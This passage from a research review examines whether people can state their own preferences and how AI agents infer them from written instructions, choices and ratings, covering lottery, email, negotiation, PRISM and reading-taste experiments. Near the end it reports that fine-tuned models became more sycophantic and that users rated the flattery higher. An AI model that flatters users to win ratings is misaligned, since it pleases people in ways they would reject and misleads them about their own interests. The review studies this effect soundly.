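| Sources | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shortness | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both columns average 0.5. Taking that average from each weight leaves 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 in the first column, and 0.1, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.1 in the second. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

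$$r=\frac{0.03+0.03+0.03+0.03}{\sqrt{0.20\times 0.20}}=0.6$$

Even that much agreement leaves room for wrong decisions. For example, briefing A might score 1 for avoiding repetition, 0.5 for figures, 1 for sources and 0 for shortness, while briefing B scores 0.5, 1, 0 and 1. Using the weights from Ruth's choices, A totals 1.5 and B totals 1.2. Using the weights she reported, A totals 1.2 and B totals 1.5, so an agent that trusted her report would send B.

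Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who ran the casino experiment, reviewed early studies in 1971. Usually, a few attributes accounted for most of a person's judgments, but the person reported spreading the weight over many. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later gave participants an easier task, which was to pick out their own set of weights from among other people's, and participants could do it.

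So people may know more about their weights than they can state when asked. This is compatible with choice blindness, because picking out one's own profile from several is a different task from objecting to a wrong profile shown alone.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that the older studies wrongly assumed everyone computes a full weighted sum of the attributes, when people often take shortcuts. They may choose on one attribute alone, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or notice which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. Fitting the full-sum model to someone who takes a shortcut yields the wrong weights, so her accurate report looks mistaken. When Morris and colleagues fitted models that allowed for these shortcuts, they found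 that only 40% of their participants used the full sum.

The researchers ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States, 723 who made choices and 421 who observed. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options described in a table of nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that anyone would ask about it. Afterwards the choosers reported how much they had cared about each attribute and which shortcuts they had used.

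The table gives the average correlation between reported weights and weights recovered from choices. The observers' figures are calculated from the reported gaps between the groups.

| Study | Choosers | Average correlation | Without single-attribute choosers | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
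| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Participants who based their choices on one attribute could score a perfect 1 by naming it. About half the participants in the home studies chose this way, compared with 15% in the film study. Leaving them out lowers the averages only a little, so they don't explain the result.

The comparison with observers matters because Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Each observer watched all 100 of one chooser's decisions and earned a bonus for accuracy, but the choosers were still more accurate without a bonus. Their reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely reason. They acknowledge that choosers might instead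 have relied on memories of past choices or private theories about themselves, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

People knew less about their method of choosing than about the weight they gave each factor. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it. Questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict it either, so an agent would learn little by asking Ruth how well she knows her own mind.

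Before publishing, the team described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to guess the results. Their average guess for the correlation was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, at 0.32. The scientists also guessed that 36% of people would report all their shortcuts correctly, which was almost exactly right.

### Parents choosing schools

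A year earlier, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. They had 202 parents of teenagers make 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. The parents then reported what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute and rated its importance from 1 to 9. The weights inferred from their choices correlated 0.54 with the percentages and 0.39 with the importance ratings.

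Cash and Oppenheimer also scored every school twice, once with each parent's stated percentages and once with the weights inferred from that parent's choices. The two scores favoured different schools in 16% of the choices. Results were similar when samples included people without children, when the schools were described by a different set of attributes, and when each school also had an overall letter grade.

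Part of the gap between these figures and those from the home studies is noise, because fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of seven weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents who followed their stated percentages perfectly, the correlation was 0.77. The real parents' correlation of 0.54 is well below that, but the gap is smaller than it would be against a perfect correlation of 1.

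A bigger part of the explanation is probably that the two teams calculated different correlations. Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine reported weights with her nine actual weights. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation across parents for each attribute, which tests whether the parents who reported caring more about it than other parents also gave it more weight in their choices. Imagine three parents whose choices put 50%, 55% and 60% of the weight on graduation rate, and who report 60%, 55% and 50%, respectively. Each is right that graduation rate matters most to her by far, so each could score well on the first measure, but the correlation for graduation rate on the second measure is −1.

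The result also depends on what people are choosing between, since Morris and colleagues' own figure drops to 0.57 for films. Together, the two papers suggest that people have a fair idea of what matters most to them and a poorer idea of how they differ from others. A new user has to supply the second kind of knowledge, because an agent's default behaviour already suits something like the average person. Ruth, however, needs to know how her weights today differ from her own weights two years ago, which neither correlation measures.

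### What the good results depend on

One possible explanation for these conflicting results is that people report their weights well when the attributes are listed for them, their choices are recent and their preferences are stable. The home studies met all three conditions. But the parents in Cash and Oppenheimer's study also had a list and had just finished choosing, so those two conditions don't guarantee a good report. It is harder to tell whether a good report requires them, because no experiment here removes one at a time.

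Morris and colleagues came close to testing the effect of the list. Before showing participants any scales, they asked them to describe in their own words how they had chosen, which is similar to what Ruth has to do in a correction box. They did not analyse those answers in the paper, but they think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes when nobody sets them out in a table. The word-pair study is consistent with this, since students hardly ever mentioned the pairs until an experimenter did. So are Bond and colleagues' studies, in which people left out nearly half of their own objectives until they saw them on a list. A list can remind people of what they care about, though the school study suggests that it won't make them good at weighing those things.

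Nisbett and Wilson predicted that reports would become less accurate over time, as people forget what they saw and fill the gap with stock explanations. The prediction is reasonable, but it wasn't one of their findings. Their participants were often wrong within minutes, and people in the choice-blindness experiments were wrong while holding the photograph. Ruth's delay would be longer, since she would be reporting on weeks of half-read briefings.

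Morris and colleagues fitted models that assume a person's weights stay the same for all 100 choices, and their checks suggested that this was roughly true. Their results, which are the most direct evidence, therefore apply to people whose preferences are stable. The best evidence on people whose preferences are changing comes from two older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson review.

In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on many issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later they put students who agreed about busing into small groups. In each group, a well-prepared student secretly working for the experimenters argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and warned them that they would check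 it against the record. The students who had switched remembered having been against busing all along, and none reported that the discussion had changed their mind. Students who had no discussion remembered their opinions accurately. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had found much the same in 1970 with people who changed their attitude after writing an essay against their own view.

These people could say what they now thought, but they didn't notice that their views had changed. Ruth may likewise be able to tell an agent how she would like tomorrow's briefing, since that requires only her current preference, but a settings page that waits for her to report a change depends on her noticing one. However, being persuaded in a single sitting is different from slowly tiring of a daily briefing, and politics may give people more reason to remember themselves as consistent.

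Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would be closer to her case. Researchers would use something participants couldn't predict, such as a subtle visual cue, to change how they choose, and then ask them what had changed about their way of choosing. If people described the change accurately, it would be hard to argue that they had merely inferred it from general theories about themselves. Without the list of attributes, the experiment would also test whether people can describe a new preference unprompted.

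## Experiments comparing written instructions with observed choices

Users usually give an AI agent a few sentences of instructions rather than ratings of nine attributes, and the agent has to infer from those sentences what they would choose. Recent experiments measure how much about users' preferences these instructions miss, by comparing what people write with what they choose or by testing how well an agent performs with their instructions.

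### Predicting a person's choices between lotteries

The economists Ellis and Huang ran the most direct test. The September 2026 version of their paper covers 267 people, and an April version covered 147. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. One pair offered $2 for certain or an even chance of $4. The screen also showed five summary figures for each lottery, including its average and maximum payments.

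Participants then wrote a prompt instructing an AI agent how to choose between new lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing, could look back at their 13 earlier choices, and knew that the agent's choices might determine their bonus. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices. The researchers did not tell them that they would use these choices to score the agents.

For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One was given the person's first 13 choices and the other was given only the prompt. Both then predicted the 13 new choices. In the September version, the agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the prompt 71%.

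Three percentage points of 13 choices is about 0.4 of a choice, so the average person lost very little by relying on her own words. An agent that knew nothing about the person still got 65%, presumably because some lotteries are better than others for nearly everyone. The prompt added six points to that baseline and the choices added nine, so the prompt helped about two-thirds as much as the choices did. But an agent needed to see only two choices to do as well as the agent with the prompt.

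A standard economic model fitted to each person's first 13 choices in the April sample predicted 76% of the new choices, about the same as the agent given those 13 choices.

The average gap is small, but results varied widely between people. The agent based on a participant's choices did better for about half of the participants, the agent based on their prompt did better for about a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. These individual results are uncertain. In the April sample, the two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three per person, so one lucky guess could decide which agent did better.

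Prompts did worst for people whose choices didn't follow a simple rule. Suppose someone takes $3 for certain over an 80% chance of $4, but then takes a 20% chance of $4 over a 25% chance of $3. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, gives each prize a value $u$, multiplies it by its probability, and counts winning nothing as zero. Under this theory,

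$$u(3) > 0.8\,u(4) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad 0.25\,u(3) > 0.20\,u(4)$$

so a person who takes the $3 in the first pair should take the chance of $3 in the second. Ellis and Huang included several questions that could expose this kind of switch. In the April sample, 24% of people never switched, and for them the two agents did equally well. Each additional switch went with a drop of about two points for the agent with the choices and more than four for the agent with the prompt. An instruction like "play it safe" probably works for someone who always plays it safe. It misleads the agent about someone who does so only when the safe option is certain.

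The agent given the choices may not serve these people better. A person may switch because she really likes certainty, or she may make a mistake that she would take back if she saw the two pairs side by side. The experiment counts her new choices as correct in both cases. If they were mistakes, an agent that followed her prompt would score lower even though it did more of what she wanted.

### Prompts written by an AI

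The prompts might have done worse because a few sentences can't convey as much information as 13 choices, or because the agent misread them. To test this, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt from each person's first 13 choices, following the same writing instructions the person had received. An agent then used Claude's prompt, without seeing those choices, to predict the person's new choices.

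The agent with the AI-written prompts was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the agent that saw the choices directly. In the April sample the figures were 74% and 75%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the AI-written prompts' lead over people's own prompts was. So a short text could give an agent nearly all of the useful information in a form it could use, though many people had not written such a text themselves.

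In the April sample, Ellis and Huang also used people's prompts to predict their first 13 choices, which participants could look at while writing. The agent predicted 69% of these correctly, no better than it did for the new choices, so the difficulty of foreseeing new lotteries was not the only problem. A prompt that simply described the choices on the screen would probably have led to more accurate predictions.

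This is the clearest evidence so far that people can have a preference and fail to put it into words, but it doesn't show whether participants missed the pattern in their choices or saw it and described it too vaguely. Researchers could test this by showing participants several AI-written prompts and asking which one describes them. Reilly and Doherty's participants could pick out their own attribute weights from among other people's. If the participants in this experiment could do the same with prompts, their difficulty would be in describing their preferences rather than noticing them.

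Some people may also not have tried very hard. The whole session lasted 29 minutes on average, and participants earned about $11, of which $5 was guaranteed. People whose prompts fitted their first choices also tended to have prompts that predicted their later ones, with a correlation of 0.47. Ellis and Huang take this as a sign that some people are better at writing informative prompts, but differences in care or in how predictable people are would produce the same correlation.

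The result also depends on which AI writes the prompts. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts were no better than people's own. When GPT-5.4 was given the prompts Claude had written, those prompts again did better than people's own. Describing someone's preferences well was evidently hard for a strong model too, even when it had 13 of that person's choices to work from.

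Those choices were also unusually informative, because Ellis and Huang designed the pairs to bring out differences in how people handle risk. But an AI that wrote Ruth a profile from her assistant's log would find no choices between long and short briefings there.

### People and agents that trusted the wrong source

Ellis and Huang also asked participants which agent they wanted to act for them, the one with their choices or the one with their prompt. In the September version, people picked the better agent no more often than they would have by chance. In the April version, 65% of people picked an agent that did at least as well as the other, but that figure includes ties. If the agents tied for about a quarter of people, as they did in the September version, choosing at random would have given about 63%.

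In April, the participants who chose the prompt expected it to do better than their choices by seven points, but it did worse by four. When people explained which agent they had picked, 77% mentioned the AI's ability and only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate. People who don't doubt their instructions have little reason to rewrite them, and may blame the agent when it gets something wrong.

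An agent with both sources could in principle ignore the worse one. In the April sample it didn't, and it was right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the agent that had only the choices. The loss came from the quarter of questions on which the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries. Each question had two options, so on these questions exactly one source was right. If the choices were right on a share $q$ of them, the overall gap of four points gives

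$$0.25\,[\,q-(1-q)\,]=0.04 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q=0.58$$

The choices were therefore a slightly better guide when they conflicted with the prompt. Claude still followed the prompt in 66% of conflicts. GPT-5.4 followed it in 52%, and did about as well with both sources as with the choices alone.

Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude's training may make it stick more closely to stated preferences, which they note has some appeal for safety. A user who writes "never spend more than $500" will want the agent to obey, regardless of what she spent last year. But when an instruction describes what she wants poorly, the agent ignores better evidence that it already has.

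### Which emails people want help with

When people state preferences about lotteries, they can at least mention odds and dollar amounts. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people would like an AI to help them draft an email, which is closer to Ruth's job. They concluded that people's own accounts actively mislead designers, but their data support a weaker claim.

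The 50 participants, who regularly handled email at work, imagined being a project manager at a large technology company. They read pairs of situations and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft the email. GPT-5 had written 16 situations, one for each combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to write, from an important or a less important sender, and routine or novel. In one, a director needs an updated timeline slide for a call in an hour, and only the completion percentages have to change. In another, the chief legal officer wants a full plan for new compliance rules by the end of next month. Each participant made 15 comparisons (750 in total) and then ranked the four features by importance.

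Lai and colleagues used the comparisons to estimate how strongly the group favoured each situation. The correlation with these estimates was 0.60 for effort, 0.24 each for sender and routineness, and about zero for urgency. Yet participants ranked urgency first on average, which the researchers call a "complete preference inversion".

The average ranks were 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, on a scale where 1 means most important and 4 least. People put effort second, almost level with urgency, whereas a complete inversion would have put it last. They seem to have overrated urgency but recognised that effort mattered.

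The finding that urgency had no effect is also uncertain, because the correlations rest on only 16 situations. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The effect of urgency may also depend on the email. Participants seemed to want help with routine urgent emails but not novel ones, although this pattern wasn't statistically significant either. A person who noticed the deadline each time but reacted differently depending on the task could truthfully call urgency important.

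The wording of the ranking question may have added to the mismatch. Participants ranked features by how important they were to an email being "worth drafting", but they had been choosing which email they wanted an AI to draft. A manager might think a deadline makes an email worth drafting and still prefer to write it herself.

To estimate how much accuracy is lost by trusting people's rankings, Lai and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the 750 choices. Three were fixed rules that weighted each feature, and one was a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees.

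| Method | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or novel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from stated rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Weights from choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |
| Random forest | learned | learned | learned | learned | 60.5% |

The 61.3% overstates the weights' accuracy, because the researchers derived them from the same 750 comparisons they used to score them. The random forest's result is fairer, because they trained it on four-fifths of the comparisons and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every comparison had been used for testing. It beat the stated rankings by 2.8 points, so some of the gap remains when the model is tested on comparisons it wasn't trained on.

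The weights in the first row also exaggerate the differences in importance that participants reported. They correspond to giving four points to the top feature in the group's overall order, three to the next, and so on. Scoring each person's ranking this way and then averaging the points gives urgency (5 − 2.06)/10, or 29%, and effort 28%, with the other two features sharing the remaining 42%. These weights are much closer to equal than the ones Lai and colleagues tested.

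Equal weights beat the stated rankings by 1.2 points, or nine comparisons out of 750. This method can't separate two situations with the same number of features in their favour, as in 27 of the 120 possible pairs, and the way the researchers broke those ties could account for the whole difference. No method did much better than 55.2%, the score for always predicting the more common outcome, so these four features left most of what people wanted unexplained.

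Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice, but in 66% of their summaries at the end. Lai and colleagues interpret this as a further sign of faulty memory. They think that people rebuilt their reasons afterwards, partly because urgent emails are memorable and partly because a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. But the increase alone is weak evidence that anyone misremembered, because the two percentages count different things. A participant who mentions urgency for three of her 15 choices has mentioned it in 20% of her reasons, and she can still accurately include it in her single summary.

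The remaining finding is that the group overrated a plausible reason, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. The study is weaker evidence on whether each person knew her own preferences, since the fixed rules used a single set of weights for everyone and 15 comparisons give only a rough estimate of an individual's weights. Relying on what people said made predictions of their choices about three points less accurate, roughly what Ellis and Huang found with lotteries.

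### Everyone with the same goal

A person who knows exactly what she wants may still instruct an agent badly. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) tested this by giving all participants the same goal. Each participant wrote one prompt for an AI agent buying a used 2020 Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it, and these agents would haggle with other participants' agents. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two agents were dividing $4,000. For example, a sale at $21,000 gained the seller $3,000 and the buyer $1,000.

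Participants earned a larger bonus the more their agents gained, so everyone wanted as much of the $4,000 as possible, and differences in taste shouldn't have mattered. Before submitting a prompt, participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked.

The results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated with one another directly. Some of the variation would have appeared even with identical prompts, since a language model's output is partly random. But the wording of the prompts accounted for about 63% of the variation in outcomes, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%, even though the agents had no information about the writers. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.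 Two people with the same car and the same aim could end up with different amounts of money because one wrote better instructions.

In *Agentic Interactions*, anyone could have stated the goal in a sentence, and the better prompts probably stood out for their tactics, such as what to offer first and when to walk away. The paper is therefore not evidence that people fail to state their preferences. It does show, as the lottery experiment can't, that people need more than self-knowledge to write a good instruction, because they also have to anticipate what the agent will do with it.

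Participants in the car study could also rehearse, which Ruth can't easily do with a briefing that arrives once a day. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, another marketplace in which AI agents traded for people, volunteers didn't have to write their own instructions. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what price and in what style, and the answers shaped the instructions for that person's agent. The interviewer takes on some of the user's work, but the user still has to know the answers.

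### Past choices after a preference has changed

None of these experiments involved a changing preference. Ellis and Huang's participants made their old and new choices within one short session, Lai and colleagues measured preferences only once, and Imas and colleagues assigned the goal. These designs favour past choices as a source of information, because nothing had happened to make those choices out of date.

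A rough calculation suggests how fragile their advantage is. Suppose that a person's preferences change after her first 13 choices, so that she now chooses the opposite lottery on a share $f$ of the new questions. Suppose also that these questions are no easier or harder to predict than the others. The agent with her old choices would have been right on 74% of them before the change, so it is now right on only 26%, and its overall accuracy becomes

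$$0.74(1-f)+0.26f = 0.74-0.48f$$

This falls to 71%, the accuracy of the prompts, when $f$ is about 0.06. If she writes her prompt after the change, and it is as good as the prompts in the experiment, a reversal on one question in 16 eliminates the advantage of the old choices.

That last condition is hard to meet, because she would have to notice the change before she could write about it. She could make new choices without noticing it. In the lottery experiment, two choices were as useful as a prompt, so two choices made after the change might be enough to correct the agent, if it could tell them apart from the old ones and gave them more weight.

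Claude's tendency to follow the prompt over observed choices could help or harm a user whose preferences have changed, depending on which is newer. If Ruth had written last week that she was tired of repeated background, an agent would be right to put her words ahead of two years of clicks. But the only instruction in her settings is two years old and her behaviour is the newer evidence, so an agent with the same tendency would keep sending long briefings.

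## What people say they want from AI and what they reward

The lotteries and emails in these experiments differed in a few ways that the researchers had chosen. An AI's answers differ in far more ways, and a reader may not notice which differences affect her opinion of an answer. To study this, researchers ask people what they want from an AI and then have them score its answers.

### The PRISM dataset

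Two recent papers draw on PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X* that 1,500 people from 75 countries took part. Before talking to any AI, each person wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was for its answers to be factual, safe, creative and so on.

Each participant then held up to seven conversations. In each one, they typed an opening message, and up to four of the study's 21 AI models answered it. They scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest. Afterwards they rated that model's first answer on each quality, said how much each quality had mattered to their choice, and wrote comments.

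This design lets researchers compare the scores one person gave to several answers to the same message, so differences between those scores can't come from some people asking harder questions or scoring more generously than others.

### General priorities

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to test whether people reward the qualities they say they value. They analysed 29,347 answers scored by 1,396 people, who had a median of six conversations each. For each of seven qualities, they wrote a simple program to measure something similar in the text.

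| Quality in the survey | Average importance | What the program measured |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 90 | Similarity in meaning to the user's message |
| Factual and informative | 89 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words |
| Well written and coherent | 87 | Absence of cut-off, repeated or invented text |
| Safe | 81 | Cautionary phrases |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | Phrases that introduce viewpoints |
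| Creative and inspiring | 70 | Variety of vocabulary |
| Reflects my values | 54 | Similarity to the user's self-description |

They also measured five features that the survey never mentioned, including length, lists and headings, and the language of refusal. Their model of the scores was, in simplified form,

$$s_{icj}=\alpha_c+\sum_k(\beta_k+\gamma_k S_{ik})\,x_{cjk}+\varepsilon_{icj}$$

Here $s_{icj}$ is person *i*'s score for answer *j* in conversation *c*, and $\alpha_c$ accounts for whatever the answers in that conversation have in common. $x_{cjk}$ is the amount of feature *k* in the answer, and $\beta_k$ is the average weight people gave it. $S_{ik}$ is how important the person said the matching quality was, compared with the other six. $\gamma_k$ is positive if people who say they value a quality more also reward it more.

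The average effect was 0.09 points, which could not be distinguished from zero. Length, which the survey had left out, had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than usual scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusal language subtracted 2.1.

This could mean that people don't know what they value, but the programs may have measured the wrong things. For example, the count of numbers and names in an answer had almost no relation to whether participants found it factual. Only two of the seven programs clearly tracked the impression they were meant to measure.

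Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the programs with other participants' impressions. For each AI model, they averaged how factual, creative or safe other people had found its answers, then checked whether people who prized a quality gave higher scores to the models rated highly on it. With this measure the average $\gamma$ was 0.93, but it fell to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality. So the particular qualities people prized helped predict which models they would like.

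The effect is still small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst scores in a conversation. Part of the improvement may come from averaging, because an average over many people is less noisy than a program's reading of one answer. If Ruth tells an assistant that she values "informative" briefings, that might help its maker choose a model for her, but it wouldn't help much in deciding how long the briefings should be.

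The reasons people gave for particular choices had a similar limit. They closely matched people's impressions of the chosen answer, but barely matched its measured features. People also found longer answers more factual. Someone who says "I chose it because it was factual" may therefore be reporting her impression correctly without realising that length contributed to it. But these data can't rule out that the longer answers did contain more facts.

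### Complaints about length

Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments and found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants, and at least one for longer answers from 24%. These figures are too low, because the search caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader identified. About a quarter of its matches were false alarms.

Even this rough count was informative. The researchers calculated the share of a person's other conversations in which she had asked for shorter answers, minus the share in which she had asked for longer ones. Moving that difference from 0 to 1 lowered the weight on length by 6.16 points. Suppose someone asked for shorter answers in one of her five other conversations. Starting from the average weight of 5.56, hers would be roughly

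$$5.56-0.2\times 6.16\approx 4.3$$

So a typical person who complained once about length would still score longer answers higher, though by a smaller margin. An agent that took her complaint to mean she wanted the shortest possible answer would overcorrect. But the median PRISM answer was only 57 words long, so someone who wanted more than that could easily want less than a twelve-page briefing.

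The relationship also held, though more weakly, when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. This matters because an agent has to act on comments it already has. Oddly, requests had no detectable link to the scores in the same conversation. This may be because people commented on the whole conversation, whereas the scores covered only its opening answers.

People's relative priorities among the seven qualities added nothing detectable to what their comments revealed about length. This suggests that a specific complaint is more useful to an agent than a general priority, at least when the agent has to adjust the thing complained about. Ruth's assistant can act more easily on "Half of this was in yesterday's briefing" than on "I value concise, relevant information," which could describe almost any reader.

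But PRISM doesn't cleanly compare specific statements with general ones. People set their priorities before seeing any answers and wrote their comments afterwards, so seeing the answers may have made the comments more useful. The survey also never asked how long an answer should be. If it had, people's replies might have predicted their scores just as well as their complaints did. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that asks people about the same features in both general and concrete terms before they see any answers.

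### How much personal information improves prediction

To test whether any of this helps an agent choose the right answer for a particular person, Chen and colleagues trained a model on everyone's scores and had it predict which of two answers a person would score higher. The model was right 65.8% of the time without using personal preferences. The researchers then added one source of personal information at a time.

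| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add which AI models the person had favoured | +0.13 |
| Add feature weights learned from the person's other scores | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better general model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

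The most useful source of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. Only the comments produced a statistically significant gain, and with twelve sources tested, one could appear significant by chance. Improving the general model helped more than eight times as much as the best source of personal information.

People may still want different things. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people put on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 after accounting for chance. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But six conversations are too few to identify those people. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated.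 The evidence for stable differences also comes mainly from one statistical method, and a less precise method that makes fewer assumptions could not confirm the figure for length.

Ruth's assistant has a much longer history to learn from, but unlike the PRISM data, that history contains no choices between longer and shorter versions.

### Readers choosing between passages

More choices per person might make individual preferences easier to detect. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people to choose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The short passages came from novels, poems, online stories and AI-written fiction. The readers first answered a survey about how much they read, why, which genres they liked and how much they cared about qualities such as rich characters or a gripping plot.

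Readers' tastes varied widely. Three people read each pair, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Chung and colleagues then trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until they had tested every choice. The best method predicted 75.8% of choices correctly, and about 70% after training on only 15.

These figures are probably too high. The researchers trained each model for ten rounds, tested it after every round and kept the best result. With only ten test questions, choosing the best result inflates the score a great deal. If a model had flipped a new coin for each answer in every round, its best score would still have averaged about 74%. Successive rounds of real training produce similar models, so the inflation is probably smaller than in the coin-flip case, but the published results don't show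 by how much.

Logistic regression, a simpler method that doesn't choose its best round in this way, was right about 62% of the time when trained on a reader's own choices. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 61% of the time when given only the reader's survey answers and demographics. On this comparison, the survey looks almost as useful as 90 choices.

But o4-mini already knew something about what readers like in general. With no information about the readers at all, it picked the passage that most of them preferred about 68% of the time. The low agreement between readers implies that each one sided with the majority of her group on about 79% of pairs. A model that guessed the majority's favourite would therefore match an individual reader about

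$$0.68\times 0.79+0.32\times 0.21\approx 60\%$$

of the time. This rough estimate ignores pairs on which readers were unsure, but it suggests that the survey answers added only about a point.

Stated taste also added nothing to what the choices revealed. Using a profile that an AI wrote from each reader's 90 choices, o4-mini was right 61% of the time, with or without her survey answers. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have asked too little, that 60 readers may be too few to learn from, or that stated taste may conflict with actual choices.

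The survey's questions were also poorly suited to the task. A reader who loves gripping plots can hardly apply that preference when choosing between two random 150-word extracts. As with the PRISM priorities, she may have described her taste correctly, but at a level that didn't help predict her choice.

### Returning participants compare four models

Predicting which answer someone prefers is different from writing one for her. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants to compare four AI models without knowing which was which:

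- The standard model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that knew nothing about the participant.
- The pooled model was the same one after fine-tuning (further training) on everyone's PRISM scores.
- The personalised model had similar training, but also learned a set of numbers for each participant from that person's own scores.
- The prompted model was an unmodified Llama model that received a written description of the participant.

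The fine-tuning raised the probability of answers that people had preferred and lowered the probability of those they had rejected. For the personalised model, the system placed a set of learned numbers in front of each request:

$$e_u=V\,w_u$$

The matrix $V$ holds ten components that all users share, and $w_u$ sets how much of each component user *u* gets. Sharing components lets the system learn a little about each person from everyone else's scores. But as with other learned parameters, users can't read or edit these numbers.

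In each of four conversations, participants first picked their favourite from the four opening answers. They then talked to all the models for at least two minutes and rated them out of 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | — |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Fine-tuning raised the rating, but most of the gain came from other people's data. Each person's own scores added about 1.5 points, a quarter of the total. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the difference between the personalised and pooled models was too small to distinguish from chance.

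The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence that written descriptions of users make a model worse, because answer length explains much of it. The prompted model's first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the standard model and 355 for the two fine-tuned ones. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model no longer did significantly worse in people's choices and rankings. The personalised model kept a significant advantage over the standard model.

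Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different versions of the prompted model. Some versions included only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment. The others added both the participant's own statement from 2023 and a profile that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from their earlier conversations and scores, so the study didn't test the statement alone.

Average ratings were 52 for the demographic versions and 59 for those with the statement and profile. The personalised model averaged 65, which implies that the standard model averaged about 59 too. So the fuller descriptions seem to have made little difference, and the demographic ones lowered the average. Kirk and colleagues caution that their prompts weren't optimised and that larger, more advanced models would probably use such descriptions better.

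When people's ratings differ from their stated preferences, the ratings are not automatically the better guide to what they want. The fine-tuned models were more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed too readily and flattered users more, and people rated sycophantic conversations higher even after adjustment for length. Few users would ask for flattery in their settings. An agent that learned from Ruth's ratings might learn to please her in ways she would reject if someone pointed them out.

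### How much shared taste fits into written criteria

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personalised model captured preferences that people can't put into words. Their experiment can't establish this, because a better description might have worked as well as the model. To find out how much words can convey, researchers need to compare a trained model with the best written criteria they can find.

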